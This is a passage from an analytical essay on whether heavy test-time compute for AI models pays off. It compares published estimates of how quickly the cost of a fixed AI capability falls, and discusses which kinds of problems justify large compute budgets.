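| Attack on weakened AES | about $100,000, plus checking | Anthropic | $2.3 million |
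| Navier–Stokes proof | $3.3 million to $19.5 million | estimate, output only | $75 million to $450 million |
| Riemann hypothesis | unpublished | – | – |

All of these are successes. A buyer who set the same budgets would also pay for failures, which the companies have mostly not described. The last column also assumes a slope that nobody has measured for problems like these.

The Riemann proof also shows how hard it is to estimate V. Mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true, so the confirmation was little surprise. They hoped a proof would bring new ideas. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge released only the Lean code, which is equivalent to about 60,000 pages and almost unreadable. Most of the value will come only when a person or model works out an explanation, which will add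 to the cost.

### Which problems pass

Finding security flaws is the strongest case for spending heavily on compute. The owner of a system gains directly from discovering a weakness before an attacker does, a working demonstration proves the weakness is real, and AISI's curves were still rising at the largest budget it tested. At the slope in AISI's illustration, $10 is the best budget for a result worth only about $130, so current test budgets are far below what a serious flaw would justify.

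Speeding up software that a company runs constantly can also be worth a lot of compute, for similar reasons. If a faster program would save $5 million a year, the first year's savings alone justify spending about $217,000 on compute, assuming each tenfold increase in compute raises the chance of success by ten percentage points. Anyone can check the result by timing the program.

Open problems in mathematics are easily worth $1,000 of compute, since even a result of modest value would justify the cost, including many failed attempts. At several million dollars, they are worth it only to a payer with another reason to want the result, such as a laboratory demonstrating its model. A university department that cares about the theorem would rarely have the money and would do better to wait.

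Everyday questions don't justify much compute. An answer worth a dollar justifies spending about four cents, or roughly 870 tokens at GPT-6 Astra's price. Extra thinking isn't worthwhile for questions of fact, whatever the answer is worth, because b is close to zero once the model has searched its memory, and looking the fact up is cheaper. Work that a competent person does for a few hundred dollars justifies spending a few dollars or tens of dollars on compute.

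Business strategy and most medical decisions can be worth millions, but the buyer often can't tell whether the hundredth answer is better than the first. A new drug can be enormously valuable, and a trial eventually tests it, but the trial costs far more than the compute used to choose it. Extra compute is worth buying if it leads to better candidates for the trial, but nobody has published a curve showing how much candidates improve with more compute.

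## Whether falling prices make the cost temporary

An answer that costs too much today may be affordable next year. In a reply to Ord written for Epoch AI, Denain accepts that long thinking is expensive when a capability is new, but argues that the expense doesn't last. Denain also points out that Ord's comparison of agent costs included only models that led the field when they came out, so it couldn't show how cheap the same work became later.

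### How fast the cost of a fixed score falls

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, collected token prices from archived copies of Artificial Analysis's pages, covering April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied each price by the number of tokens the model had used on a test. This gives the cost of running the whole test, so a model with cheap tokens gains nothing if it writes far more of them. They dropped any model that was both worse and more expensive than an earlier one, then fitted the equation

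log(cost) = β₀ + β₁·logit(score) + β₂·t

Here t is time, and logit(score) is ln(score/(1 − score)), which spreads out scores near 0% and 100%. β₂ is the rate at which the cost changes over time for a fixed score.

The cost of a given score fell about 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold on the practice AIME papers. On SWE-bench Verified it fell 4.7-fold, but that estimate uses only 13 data points, and its 90% interval runs from a rise of almost 50% to a 32-fold fall. Gundlach and colleagues summarise the decline as five to ten times a year.

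Denain gives the same range as a very rough trend. For example, in April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million. Its tokens cost a little over three times as much, so the total cost fell only about threefold, which is a fivefold fall at a yearly rate. Denain also imagines an AI that can copy the web interface of a complex economic model for $50,000. If the cost fell tenfold a year, the job would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two, compared with $2,000 after two years if it fell fivefold a year.

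Roodman finds a faster fall of 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year (1/0.53⁴), in the lowest cost of reaching each score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports annual falls of 16- to 19-fold for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for games. In one example, a model that OpenAI released in January 2025 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for 30 cents a question. Under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold fall.

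### Why the estimates disagree

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the price per token of reaching a given test score fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond fell 40-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues give two reasons why their own figures are lower. Token prices don't account for the extra tokens that reasoning models write, and Epoch's data start in the first years of the market, when prices may have fallen unusually fast.

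The cost of a capability also falls much faster when it is new. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a score falls 66% a quarter (75-fold a year) when a model first reaches it, but only 32% a quarter (4.7-fold a year) two years later. Gundlach and colleagues see something similar on GPQA Diamond, where costs fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. This may be because companies charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. The average rate of decline across many scores therefore depends on how many of them were new.

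*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gives the lowest estimate. Zhu combined 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale built from 4,605 test scores. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price of a token from an equally capable model fell about 40% a year, with an interval from 10% to 59%. This estimate covers every model on sale, but even the cheapest token above a fixed level of capability fell in price by only 37% or 57% a year, depending on the level.

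*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) weights models by how much people use them and finds a fall of 71% a year.

| Estimate | What it measures | Period | Yearly fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a test score | since 2023 | 13 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a test score, competitive models only | April 2024 – November 2025 | 5 to 10 times |
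| Denain | Cost of a given capability, rough trend | 2025 | 5 to 10 times |
| *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | Token price at equal capability, weighted by use | February 2024 – October 2026 | 3.4 times |
| Zhu | Token price at equal capability, unweighted | January 2025 – July 2026 | 1.7 times |

The last two rows leave out savings from shorter answers, which accounted for all of the savings on FrontierMath. The first three rows are therefore more relevant to someone who wants a result regardless of token count. Zhu also estimated the price per completed task and couldn't establish that it fell. However, Zhu had token counts for only 14 of the 87 models on Roodman's list of cheapest options, all from a single measurement in mid-2026, and says these data can't test Roodman's result.

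According to Zhu and *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, companies rarely cut the price of a model already on sale. Zhu puts the fall for existing models at 7% a year. Nearly all of the saving goes to buyers who switch to a new model, and it comes in jumps, with half of the total fall in Zhu's index occurring in February and September 2025. A company that has built and tested a product around one model saves little until it rebuilds and retests the product around a new one.

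### Where the savings come from

Denain lists several causes. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate the reasoning of a large one. Models also learn to reason more briefly, as Anthropic's did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. Better serving software lowers the cost of each token. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together, which is faster than having the large one write them one by one. Each generation of chips also does more computation per dollar.

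Gundlach and colleagues estimated how much each kind of improvement contributes. They compared all models with open-weight ones, which sell close to cost because anyone can host them, and treated the difference as the effect of competition. They then removed the effect of a 30% yearly fall in the price of computation.

| Test | Competition | Cheaper hardware | Better models and software | Total |
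|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 3.2 times | 5.3 times |
| Practice AIME | 2.5 times | 1.4 times | 3.3 times | 11.7 times |

Competition can lower prices only until the profit margin is gone. The other two causes together lower prices by a factor of about 4.6 a year on both tests, which is probably a better guide to the long run than the factor of 13. Even this rate may not last. Denain suspects that models below some size can't have strong general abilities, however well developers train them, which would limit the savings from distillation.

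### A million dollars now, a hundred next year

Brown uses falling prices to argue for expensive runs. In the Stanford slides, he writes that "capabilities that cost $1M today might cost $100 next year", and calls large-scale test-time compute a window into the future. A lab that pays for the expensive run sees what many people will soon be able to buy, and can prepare for it. Cottier (2025) made much the same case a year earlier in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*. Cottier thought thorough testing might cost millions of dollars a year, and that without it society would have little warning of abilities about to become cheap.

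Brown's numbers imply a 10,000-fold fall in a year, far above any measured trend:

| Yearly fall | Cost of a $1 million capability after one year | After two years | Time until it costs $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | $200,000 | $40,000 | 5.7 years |
| 10 times | $100,000 | $10,000 | 4 years |
| 13 times | $77,000 | $5,900 | 3.6 years |
| 10,000 times | $100 | 1 cent | 1 year |

New abilities do get cheaper faster than old ones. If the rate of decline slows steadily from Roodman and Bye's 66% a quarter to 32% over two years and then stays there, the $1 million capability would cost about $27,000 after one year and $2,900 after two. It would still take more than four years to reach $100.

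Over shorter periods, some prices have fallen at close to Brown's rate. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, published in August 2026, tracks the cost per task of reaching a fixed score on Artificial Analysis's index. For one level of capability, that cost fell from $1.22 in February to 2.2 cents in August, a 56-fold drop in under six months. At that rate, the cost would fall about 3,100-fold in a year. But the article puts the general pace at 100-fold in about a year, so the 56-fold drop was unusually fast.

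A 10,000-fold fall is most plausible for a hard problem with a checkable answer. If an attempt costs $100 and one in 10,000 succeeds, a solution costs $1 million. If an attempt with the next model costs $10 and one in ten succeeds, a solution costs $100. The lower price accounts for a tenfold fall and the higher success rate for the other 1,000-fold. Success rates can jump like this when a model is close to gaining an ability. Brown estimates that each release cuts the cost of a result like the unit distance disproof by at least ten times, which would also give at least a 10,000-fold fall after four releases. So the slide may describe a few problems at the edge of what models can do, but it is hundreds of times too optimistic for capabilities in general.

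Expensive runs still work as previews if prices fall more slowly than in Brown's version of the argument, and they leave more time to prepare. If prices fall by a factor of 13 each year, a $1 million run shows what about $6,000 will buy in two years. The preview is a minimum for what is coming, because it covers only what the current model can do with more compute. On the 68 open Erdős conjectures, GPT-5.6 Sol solved none and GPT-6 Astra solved two under the same limits. A bigger budget might not have let Sol solve either of them.

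### Spending at the frontier

Ord is concerned with people who always want the newest ability, and their costs have been rising. Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running whichever model held the record rose 3- to 18-fold a year on the three tests. They explain that if prices fall tenfold while the next improvement takes a hundred times as much compute, the best available result costs ten times as much as before. On GPQA Diamond, they link roughly half of the measured progress to higher spending.

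AISI's cybersecurity results allow a rough estimate of how the two effects combine. The length of the tasks models could complete was growing about sixfold a year, and at the measured exponent of 0.65, a task six times longer takes about 16 times the tokens. If the price of a fixed capability falls 13-fold in the same year, the longest task costs about 20% more than the year before, but it contains six times as much work, so each hour of work costs about 80% less. If the price falls fivefold, the longest task costs about three times as much, and each hour of work costs about half what it did.

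This calculation combines tests from different fields, and METR's result for Opus 4.5 suggests that extra tokens may not increase the length of software tasks a model can complete in the same way. Still, the calculation shows how Denain and Ord can both be right, since the largest bills can grow every year while each hour of work gets cheaper.

Buyers seem to use much of the saving to get better models. According to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, the average price people paid per token fell 17% a year, while the price of equal capability fell 71%. Cheaper models also create new uses. CatalystNeuro wanted to check about 10,000 scientific papers for reuse of certain datasets. At March 2026 prices, this would have cost several thousand dollars, so the company would have checked only a sample. By August, it could check them all for a little over $100.

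Falling prices also limit how long the unequal access that worries Ord can last for any given capability. If one version of a model costs ten times more than another, a 13-fold yearly fall in price brings the expensive one down to the cheap one's old price in about 11 months, and a hundredfold gap takes about 22 months. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. But by the time a capability becomes cheap, wealthier buyers have a newer one, so access to the latest capabilities remains unequal.

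### What the price data leave out

Every estimate above relies on test scores, which may make small models look better than they are in practice. Denain says heavily distilled models seem more brittle, and that tests may exaggerate how fast prices are falling because these models do disproportionately well on them.

Zhu's results show how much this could matter. Zhu used ten older benchmarks as anchors to compare old and new models on one scale. Six of the nine that Zhu could test showed a pattern consistent with newer models having seen the questions in training. Removing those six barely changed the models' ranking, but it changed the gaps between them. With the simplest treatment of measurement error, the estimated yearly price decline shrank from 59% to 32%. Under Zhu's main method, it shrank from 40% to 29%, a difference that could be due to chance. Roodman's estimate might shrink similarly,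 since it also uses GPQA Diamond, one of Zhu's anchors.

Posted prices can also differ from what companies spend. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article asked whether investors are paying for part of the fall, since AI companies sell at a loss. Wickham (2026), in *How much do tokens really cost?*, thinks this is mostly untrue, and looks for evidence in the price of Kimi K3, an open model that several companies host. A host that didn't develop the model has little reason to sell it below cost for long. Prices for open models have also fallen by a factor of about 4.6 a year, which is further evidence that subsidies don't explain most of the trend. Discounts for bulk buyers have the opposite effect to subsidies, because they make posted prices higher than what large customers pay.

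Another reader noted that finished work also needs retries, checks and human approval, and expected the price of these to fall more slowly. Suppose an answer takes $100 of compute to produce and $200 of an expert's time to check. If the price of compute falls 13-fold, the total falls from $300 to about $208, or only 31%. Two researchers spent nearly a month checking the attack on weakened AES. In mathematics, a model can do more of this work by writing a proof that a computer checks, so the total falls faster.

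### How much thinking the chips can supply

Lower prices help only if there are enough chips to meet demand. Epoch AI's *Publications* page for November 2026 reports that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. Capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing capacity. Epoch AI's measure of inference capacity includes memory and the connections between chips, which probably accounts for much of the difference. Anthropic's bill for chips, data centres and the like was almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023.

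If better models and software cut the compute per task to about a third each year, then 4.6 times the capacity can handle about 15 times as many tasks of the same kind. But if a record-setting run on the hardest tasks takes 3 to 18 times more compute each year, the same capacity can handle at most one and a half times as many of those runs, and possibly only a quarter as many.

In *The Epoch Brief*, Stewart (2026) gives an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion AI agents that could soon be running, assuming they use cheap models. If each agent used 100 times more compute, only about 20 million could run. Brown makes a related point about strategy in his slides, that people undervalue the capacity to run models.

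A shortage can also stop prices from falling. Zhu's index didn't fall between January and July 2026, although its interval ranges from a 17% fall to a 32% rise. Zhu doesn't attribute this to scarce chips, and a lack of cheap new models would have the same effect on the index. CatalystNeuro's 56-fold fall happened in almost the same months, which shows that the price of the best deal can drop sharply even when prices across the market don't fall.

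### Pricing the same tasks every year

Most of the evidence comes from short questions. The data on long software tasks are so thin that Gundlach and colleagues can't rule out rising costs. A better study would use a private set of tasks that take people between an hour and several weeks, and measure the cost per success with each new model, including failed attempts and checking. For open models, it would also record the cost of running the tasks on rented chips, which would show whether subsidies distort the prices.

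Denain's argument would hold for long tasks as well as exam questions if the cost of each task fell at least fivefold a year for the first two years after a model first completed it. The same study could track the cost of the longest task any model could complete. If that cost kept rising while the cost of every task completed earlier fell, buyers who need the newest capabilities would face the persistent cost Ord describes.

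Brown's figure needs its own test. The attack on HAWK cost about $100,000 in July 2026, so at Brown's rate it would cost $10 a year later. But Anthropic has published the attack, so newer models may have learned it in training. A lab would have to solve several expensive problems, keep the solutions unpublished and out of its training data for a year, and then give the problems to its next models. If a $100,000 problem then typically cost about $10 to solve, that would support Brown's figure, while a cost near $7,700 would support Roodman's.
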